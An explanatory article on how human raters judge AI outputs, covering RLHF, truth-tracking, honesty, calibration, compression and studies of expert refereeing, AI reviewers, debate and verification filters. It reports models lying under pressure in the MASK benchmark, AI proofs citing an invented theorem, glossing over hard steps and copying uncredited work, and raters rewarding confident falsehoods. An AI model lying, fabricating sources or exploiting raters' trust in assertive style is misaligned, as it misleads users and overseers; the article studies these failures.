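# Human raters and the truth-tracking and compressibility of AI outputs

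## What raters are asked to judge, and how each property is defined

A large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text, and produces its output by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. In human evaluation, people called raters read these outputs and either score them or pick the better of two. Developers use the results to compare and train models. A rater normally gives one overall choice or score, called a preference rating, and does not separately check whether each claim is true, whether the stated confidence is justified, or how much of the text is padding. These properties have exact definitions, most of them older than language models, and several are not properties of a single piece of text.

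### Collecting ratings and training on them

Arena, a public website that used to go by the name LMArena, is a good place to see how comparison works. A visitor types a prompt, gets two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes from the anonymous stage count toward the ranking. The site converts votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that gives each competitor a single number $r$ and sets

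$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A and B have equal numbers, each is equally likely to win. If A's number is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that developers receive some of the feedback visitors give. LMArena wrote that votes had already changed how labs train models and which models they release.

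The main method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs receive high predicted rewards.

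The reward model usually uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but a neural network computes $r$ from the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference, so the reward has no natural zero. The book describes the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement.

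This process preserves very little of a rater's opinion. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. If a rater finds one response true but dull and the other lively but doubtful, the signal records only which one the rater preferred, not why.

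Most raters for the leading models are professionals. A developer agrees on detailed written instructions with a data vendor, then receives comparisons in weekly batches. One of the smaller contracts costs $500,000. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics and other domains where a program can check answers, developers also reward correct answers directly. Model judges (language models that score outputs in place of raters) do a growing share of the remaining scoring. Even so, Lambert reports that frontier labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

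A preference rating still doesn't measure truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and adds that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for its confidence.

### Truth-tracking, accuracy and honesty

Accuracy is the share of claims that a model gets right. It can be fairly high even when the model's answers have no connection to the facts. A model that answers "true" to every claim scores 70% on a list where 70% of the claims are true, and 20% on a list where 20% are true.

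What this model lacks is truth-tracking. The term comes from a theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, asked what has to hold, beyond a person's having a true belief, for that person to know something. Nozick's answer adds two conditions to the truth of a claim $p$ and the person's belief in it:

- If $p$ were not true, the person would not believe $p$.
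- If $p$ were true, the person would believe $p$.

Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. Suppose a driver in a region full of papier-mâché barn replicas sees a real barn and believes it is a barn. The belief is true, but if the object had not been a barn, it might well have been a replica, and the driver would have believed the same thing. The first condition therefore fails. For the second condition, Nozick borrows a case in which newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. That person would have given up the belief after reading any later paper, so the second condition fails, and the belief is true by a different kind of luck.

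The conditions apply to a language model if "believes" is replaced with "outputs". A model that always answers "true" meets the second condition for every claim but fails the first, and a model that always answers "false" does the reverse. A tester can estimate how well a model meets both conditions by measuring how often it accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones. Both rates are 100% for the always-"true" model and 70% for a model that answers "true" at random 70% of the time. Neither model tracks the truth, because a model that did would accept true claims more often than false ones.

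The translation is not perfect. The number 7 is prime in every nearby situation, so for mathematics the tester has to vary the claim (is 91 prime?) instead of the world. Nozick's full definition also holds fixed how the person arrives at the belief. For a language model, that presumably means fixing the prompt, the documents it can retrieve and the tools it can run, since the same model may track the truth about a company's accounts only when the accounts are attached.

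Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, for a pattern of support that makes correct outputs likely to hold up across checks and neighbouring cases. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A calibrated instrument with logs and reference standards can support that sentence, but a text-only model can also produce it because numbers of that kind fit the genre. The words and their truth conditions are the same in both cases, and a rater reading the sentence does not see how it was produced. Reynolds proposes testing the prediction that training on preference judgments should improve conversational fit before it improves this kind of support.

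*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate when its beliefs match the truth, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement. The paper's working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. The researchers asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and compared the answers with what the model stated under a prompt that gave it a reason to lie.

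Of the 30 models tested, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025, so the percentages are surely out of date, but the result shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Measuring this took at least four prompts per fact. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards honesty as operationally undefined when researchers cannot find out what a model assesses to be true.

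### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to every claim on the earlier list, where 70% of claims are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities do not distinguish true claims from false ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of a weather forecast for Seattle on July 4 that repeats the historical record for that date. It is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the stated probabilities are. They argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated.

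A scoring rule combines the two in one number. Let $p$ be the probability a forecaster states for a claim, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better (Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign and speak of rewards). For a forecast of 0.7:

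| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.51 |
| The claim is false | 0.7² = 0.49 | 1.74 |

In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out, a rule is proper if no other report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Both rules above are strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected penalty is

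$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero also gives $p=q$, and stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.88 to 1.10.

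A reasonable-looking scoring rule can easily reward dishonesty. If the penalty is the distance between $p$ and $y$, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards overstating confidence. Waghmare and Ziegel recount that Brier's aim in 1950 was a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

Proper rules also reward sharpness. On the 70% list, the model that always states 0.7 averages a Brier score of 0.21. A model that states 0.9 for half the claims and 0.5 for the rest, and is calibrated on both halves, averages 0.17. The model that answers "true" with full certainty averages 0.30, and its logarithmic penalty is infinite after the first false claim. However, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

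The usual loss for training a reward model is a logarithmic score on its predictions of raters' votes. A reward model could therefore predict votes very well, with perfect calibration, even if those votes do not reflect whether the claims are true.

### Surprisal, entropy and code length

The logarithmic score can also be read as a length. The surprisal of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An event of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight equally likely possibilities. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the truth of a claim drawn from the 70% list has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

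The code length of a text under a given model is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$\sum_{i} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, gives this as the approximate size of the file that arithmetic coding would produce. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues describe the method in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has width 1/64, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 bits, plus at most 2 bits of overhead. A decoder with the same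 model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly.

Likely tokens leave wide intervals, which need few bits, so a model that predicts a text well compresses it well. Averaged over real text, the code length equals the cross-entropy, which developers minimise when they first train a language model on large amounts of text, so they are also training a compressor. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, shrank image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the PNG format.

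In principle, one can also turn any compressor into a predictor by giving a text of compressed length $L$ the probability $2^{-L}$, but the predictors that researchers have built this way are poor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains why. It proves that next-token prediction is equivalent, to within 2 bits, to compression that preserves order, meaning that the compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. Arithmetic coding has this property, but many other compressors don't. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as most cryptographers believe, then the equivalence doesn't hold for compressors in general, because there is data that some efficient compressor shrinks to the theoretical minimum but that every efficient next-token predictor predicts badly.

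A short code length means that a text is predictable under the model, and a popular misconception can be very predictable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) links better compression to better benchmark scores across models, but this does not show that any particular sentence is true.

### The shortest description, and shared information

Code length always depends on the choice of model. Kolmogorov complexity is meant to remove that dependence. It defines $K(x)$ as the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ and stops. No procedure can compute $K(x)$ for every string, which Cope and McBurney (2021) acknowledge in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, where they use it to build a measure of understanding. Changing the programming language also shifts $K(x)$ by a constant, which matters a good deal for short strings.

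Minimum description length, a related but more practical measure, adds the bits needed to write down a model to the bits needed to write the data with that model's help, and selects the model with the smallest total. The model can take far more bits than the data. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the ordinary file compressor gzip compressed it to 32.3%. Counting the model's parameters as part of the compressed file raises Llama 2's figure to 1,408.9% and leaves gzip's unchanged.

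Two strings of 20 symbols make the definitions concrete:

- ABABABABABABABABABAB
- ABBABAAABBABBBAABABA

Under a model that treats each symbol as a fair coin flip, both cost exactly 20 bits. Now take a model that gives 99% probability to a change of letter at each step. The first string costs about 1.3 bits. The second, which repeats a letter seven times, costs about 48. As for programs, "print AB ten times" describes the first string, and for the second there seems to be nothing much better than writing it out. (At this length the size of the print command matters as much as the pattern. With 20 million symbols the contrast would be enormous.)

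Most strings resemble the second. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 two-valued symbols but only 1,023 binary codes shorter than 10 bits, so a lossless method can compress at most one string in a thousand to less than half its length.

In a looser, everyday sense, a paragraph is also "compressible" if an editor could shorten it without losing its meaning. This differs from lossless compressibility. For example, a random string of letters is hard for any lossless compressor to shorten, but an editor could delete it because it has no meaning.

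Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, where $H$ is entropy. The truth of each claim on the 70% list carries 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Hearing the answer of the model that always says "true" removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. For a model that is always right, the mutual information is the full 0.88 bits. It is also 0.88 bits for a model that is always wrong, because a listener who knew this could reverse every answer. Mutual information therefore does not measure how often a model's answers agree with the truth.

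### One text and a whole distribution

Suppose two models are asked to flip a coin. One always outputs "heads" and the other outputs "heads" half the time, so the entropy of the first is zero and that of the second is one bit. A rater who sees a single reply of "heads" from each cannot detect this difference, however careful or expert they are, because the two texts are identical.

| Property | What it belongs to | What a tester needs besides the text |
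|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | one claim, or a set of them | the facts |
| Honesty | a statement and the model behind it | the model's answers to neutral questions |
| Truth-tracking | a model's behaviour across true and false cases | comparable cases with known answers |
| Calibration | many stated probabilities | the outcomes |
| Surprisal, code length | one text under one model | that model's probabilities |
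| Kolmogorov complexity | one text, up to a constant | a choice of programming language; no general method computes it |
| Entropy | a distribution of outputs | the probabilities, or many samples |
| Mutual information | two variables together | their joint distribution, or many paired cases |

Judging calibration requires fairly large samples, because a single claim gives almost no evidence for or against it. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated on claims made with 70% confidence, the share that comes true in a batch of 100 independent claims will typically miss 70% by four or five percentage points.

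The same is true of randomness. A fair coin is equally likely to produce the alternating string above and the irregular one, each with probability one in 1,048,576. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003) propose that someone who calls the irregular string random is inferring what kind of process generated it. Such an inference can be sensible and still be wrong in a particular case.

### Where the views part

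Researchers disagree about how to handle properties that a rater cannot judge from the text alone. Some would keep human judgement as the standard and improve it, for instance with better instructions or expert raters. Others would check outputs against the world wherever possible, using later outcomes, answer keys (sets of reference answers taken as correct) or formal proof. For questions without an answer key, proponents of peer prediction would measure shared information by scoring an answer on how much it helps to predict other answers, while others would test coherence, meaning whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Another proposal is to measure the code length or compressibility of the text itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether raters' errors cancel out or are biased in the same direction, and whether a measure that involves no check against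 the facts can distinguish a true account from a well-organised false one.

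## The view that human judgement should remain the standard

Some properties that people want in an output depend on readers by definition. An explanation is clear if its intended readers can follow it, and a research idea is useful if other people can do something with it. If every specialist in a field found a proof bewildering, no measurement could show that the proof was clear to them. Defenders of human judgement can therefore argue that careful ratings of clarity, insight and usefulness need no deeper standard to justify them.

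Supporters of this view can add that most replacements for raters still depend on people. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents do harm while carrying out innocent-looking requests, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a model judge. To check this judge, the researchers showed 300 of its verdicts to three human reviewers. The judge matched the majority 90.0% of the time, and pairs of reviewers matched each other 93.3% of the time. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that control robots respond to risk, compares several model judges with the consensus of two experts. Even measures without raters often depend on what people did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written research proposals with the papers that human researchers published the following year, and *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations.

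This shows that validation usually starts with human judgement, but not that the judgement is right, because a judge tuned to agree with people will learn their mistakes too. In *BARC-Bench*, the reviewers also saw the judge's verdicts when they assessed the cases, which may have raised the agreement. Some scoring doesn't need a human rater, such as checking a forecast against what happened.

Another argument, made by Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, is that a program checks only the version of a claim that someone has translated into its language. If a paper gives a largest value of 0.37, the author may mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure, and checking one reading may not verify the other. The three authors cite a proof that no algorithm can always tell when a translation into formal mathematics is unfaithful, and conclude that a person responsible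 for the claim has to choose the reading.

These arguments don't defend ordinary preference ratings, which raters often give quickly, outside their own field and in answer to one broad question. Defenders of human judgement can blame the resulting errors on the procedure and fix it with specialists, more time, better tools and narrower questions. These fixes have a good record for judging whether proofs are correct, a mixed record for judging whether scientific criticism is correct, and a weak record for judging whether research ideas are promising. They can't help with calibration or entropy, which no reader can assess from a single text.

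### Specialists refereeing proofs

Conditions for human judgement are best in mathematics, where correctness has a definite answer and specialists can take the time to find it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, written by academic teams, that call publicly available models. Together they produced 39 solutions, and a technical fault lost the fortieth.

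The organisers recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem, and sent every solution to two or three of them. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and brought the referees together at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the solutions. A referee could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If a solution had a gap, the choice between minor and major revisions depended on whether the referee would trust a specialist to repair it without checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Unlike a single preference rating, this rule separated correctness from style.

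Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five as essentially flawless and twelve with minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. (Newer models would surely do better, but the grading is what matters here.)

The referees caught errors that a careful general reader would probably miss. One solution, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed heat equation, misquoted a theorem as holding everywhere. The theorem holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions can exist but have total probability zero, and those exceptions were what made the problem difficult. The editors described the error as "subtle for a non-expert to isolate", and all three referees recommended rejection. A solution in geometry relied on a theorem supposedly from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set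 the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees noticed the error.

These two cases fit a pattern that came up repeatedly in the referees' reports. The systems worked through routine steps in great detail and then covered the hardest step with a vague phrase or a citation. A rater who took thoroughness as a sign of correctness would be judging the work by its routine steps rather than its hardest one.

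Specialists also recognised borrowed work. Several solutions to another geometry problem followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and even in the diagram labels, without crediting it for the argument. The referees did pass some work they disliked. One solution never defined a term it used throughout, and the referees agreed that the write-up fell short of publication standards, but the mathematics was right and the solution received minor revisions.

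The disagreements the editors describe are between neighbouring grades. For a solution in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". A solution about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence, relied on a supposedly known fact that is missing from the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The editors rejected the solution.

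Specialist refereeing therefore works well for judging whether a proof is correct, with two reservations. The referees could compare the AI solutions with a human proof, which a referee of new research cannot do. The organisers also did not plant known bad proofs among the 39, so the exercise does not measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right.

Refereeing on this scale also takes a lot of work. Eigner and colleagues write that OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Assigning two referees to each manuscript would require 1,438 reports.

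Reviewers found that checking even ten results was a lot of work. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and also published versions that a proof assistant could check. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined the 18 reports that reviewers had written on the results by late August. They found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. However, they assessed the reports and did not reconstruct the proofs. Their audit is also not an outside check, because they cite the collection of reports itself under the name Sienicki. Three of the ten results had only one report each. For another, one of the two reviewers wanted major revisions because some analytic steps were too compressed to verify.

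The audit also includes a small example of a reviewer's error being corrected. A reviewer of a proof in quantum information reported an apparent confusion between success and failure in one condition. Automatic text extraction from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was sound for the altered formula but not for the one in the paper, and it was withdrawn after the typeset page was checked. Defenders of human judgement can cite this as a very clear case of an error caused by procedure.

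### From correctness to significance and promise

Outside mathematics, specialists agree less often, and overall verdicts are especially unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as one reason to judge reviews by their individual criticisms rather than their verdicts.

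Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale and, for those that were at least marginally significant, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper.

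| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than the best model, but the model more often made criticisms that met all three conditions. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. The comparison is slightly uneven because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and had to support each with quotations, while the human reviewers could write as many as they liked in any form. The models also date from late 2025.

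To test the scientists themselves, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of the criticisms. The two agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases and on significance in 59.9%. The first figure looks better than it is. When almost every criticism is correct, two people will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For correctness, kappa was only 0.28, which implies a chance agreement of about 80%. If both scientists called criticisms incorrect equally often, it also implies that when one of them did so, the other agreed only a little more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low when one answer dominates. On that measure agreement was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.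 Either way, the scientists mostly agreed that a criticism was correct, but they were much less consistent about which ones were wrong.

The study gives another reason to keep several people involved. When the criticisms of two AI reviewers of the same paper were compared in pairs, 21% of the pairs overlapped, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second model therefore adds less new criticism than a second person does. But 26% of the AI criticisms raised a point that no human reviewer had made, and experts judged about four in five of those correct.

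Judging the promise of an idea is harder still, because the work that would test it has not been done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this by generating 135 research proposals with Claude Opus 4.6 and having ten AI safety researchers score them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To check whether the resulting preferences meant anything, Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of the other pair, which had discussed the proposals separately.

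Across all the comparisons, the researchers' preferences were close to noise. They agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion and 49% after, where coin flips would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built their test from such judgements, and kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that experts are 77% accurate on the resulting 92 pairs, but this figure describes cases where one expert was sure and saw a large difference.

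The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were within the range of chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

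The gap between 77% and 60% supports human judgement only in a limited sense, because the answer key consists of the researchers' own preferences and nobody carried out the proposals. A model that was better than the ten researchers at recognising productive research would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers may also have had too little time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues did not test whether more time would help. They did show that confidence can help identify the judgements that other experts will share.

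### Critiques and debate

A model might supply some of the time or knowledge that raters lack. In the simplest arrangement, a model writes a critique of an output, and a person then uses the critique to help judge the output. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2022 and found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

In a debate, two models defend different answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is trying to expose it. Early trials gave conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024 Khan and colleagues ran longer debates about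 stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story, which isn't possible in many real disputes.

Researchers have since worked harder on checking the criticisms themselves. A model that looks hard for errors will also invent some, and each invented error takes the rater time to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for errors from the judgement of whether they are real. Adding this second step to a debate between models about mathematical solutions raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 78.8% to 84.6%, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected in both cases. The debate had no human judge, so this was an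 improvement in the filter rather than in human judgement.

### Filtering before experts review

The main purpose of the method, which Nie and colleagues call OSVerify, is to decide which solutions an expert needs to read at all. It works in four steps:

1. A model divides a written solution into two parts and divides each part again. It keeps the whole, the halves and the quarters.
2. For each of these pieces, and with the full solution in view, a model lists possible errors.
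3. A second model, the validator, examines each alleged error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts becomes the error's score.
4. The solution takes the score of its worst alleged error. OSVerify rejects solutions above a threshold, and experts read the rest.

The threshold matters because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one is costly. Nie and colleagues fix the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, for instance at 5%, and then reject as many invalid ones as they can. If a fraction $p$ of all solutions are valid, and the filter rejects a share $f$ of the valid solutions and a share $r$ of the invalid ones, then the number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is

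$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}.$$

Suppose one solution in ten is valid. Without a filter, the expert reads ten solutions for each valid one. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler filter that asks a model 16 times whether the whole solution is right and counts the votes. On research-level problems, when each filter was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, voting rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. By the formula, the expert would read about 7.1 solutions per valid one after voting and about 5.0 after OSVerify.

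OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions awaiting review by an average of 46% across three sets of mathematical problems, and further training of the validator raised this to 57%. These figures come from rejection rates on solutions whose validity people had already established, and the study did not measure how long experts spent reviewing. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to report the results, so the filter would probably do somewhat worse in real use. On one set of competition problems, the untrained version with the weaker of two models could not reject any invalid solutions without also rejecting a valid one.

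At the research level, 42% of the invalid solutions still got past the filter to the expert. Their errors are presumably hard for models to detect and may be hard for human readers too, so a filter can reduce the number of solutions an expert has to judge without making the remaining ones easier to judge.

Outside these tests, Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to check 11 preprints in which OpenAI reported solutions to major mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, although the main conclusions still held after revision. This is good evidence that AI criticism can help with correctness when a specialist decides whether each alleged error is real.

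### When the aid is wrong

Raters often have to use an aid in areas where they could not have found the errors themselves. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether raters can tell when such an aid misleads them. EduPanel is a model judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and explains its scores. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated twelve videos on their own. In a second round they saw EduPanel's scores and explanations, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points, planting 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The participants knew that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

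The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often: 55% of those that were four points off, compared with 29% of those that were two points off. If one in ten of the AI's scores were wrong, experts checking 1,000 scores at these rates would object to 44 wrong ones and 90 right ones, and would miss 56 wrong ones.

The aid did seem to help on the scores that the researchers had not altered, where the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read EduPanel's comments. The improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first ratings.

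The clearest benefit was that EduPanel detected a factual error in a biology video, whose narrator had put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation, and one had said they did not know enough biology to judge it. The experts were experienced teachers, but not specialists in every subject they rated.

The experts rarely acted on what they read. They changed 17% of their ratings where the AI's score was correct and 21% where it was a planted error. This reluctance limited both the damage from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

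## Whether raters' mistakes about truth are systematic

All twelve teachers in the EduPanel test accepted the same false explanation of DNA replication, so on that point twelve raters were no better than one. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when many people judge the same output, so a large group can be reliable even if its members are not. But mistakes caused by a shared cue don't cancel out. If most raters take a confident tone as a sign of truth, most of them will accept a falsehood that is stated confidently.

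Suppose raters have to choose between a true answer and a false one, and each decides independently. When both answers have the same style, a rater picks the true one 60% of the time. When the false answer is the more assertive of the two, the figure drops to 40%. A majority vote then picks the true answer this often:

| Number of raters | Same style | False answer more assertive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
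| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

For an odd number $n$ of raters who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose raters independently judge whether a claim is true, and each is right with probability $p$. As raters are added, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below one half. This result goes back to Condorcet's 1785 work on juries.

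Average accuracy can hide systematic mistakes. If the two answers share a style in seven comparisons out of ten, a single rater is right 54% of the time and a panel of 101 is right 69% of the time, but about 95% of the panel's mistakes favour an assertive falsehood, compared with 39% of the single rater's. Averaging scores likewise divides the random part of the error by the square root of the number of raters but leaves any bias they share unchanged.

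The harm depends on how far style shifts raters' judgements of truth. If assertiveness lowered each rater's accuracy only from 60% to 52%, a panel of 101 would still be right about 66% of the time, and a large enough panel would almost always be right.

### Assertive wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) were, as far as they knew, the first to test this on language models. They began by asking what an overall rating captures. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by models, and marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

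A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting material in the prompt (inconsistency). Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts.

Factual errors may have received a low weight because the people giving overall scores cared little about facts or failed to check them. The people marking errors may also have marked factual ones unreliably, which would shrink the estimated weight even if the scorers did care. Agreement between crowdworkers was lowest for factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, against 0.94 for refusals). Either way, the overall score is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

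Hosking and colleagues also included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. However, they also marked the misplaced responses as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Neither kind of error depends on the prompt, and the instructions had asked about factual accuracy in absolute terms. Raters seem to become more willing to believe that a response is false once they have decided that it is bad.

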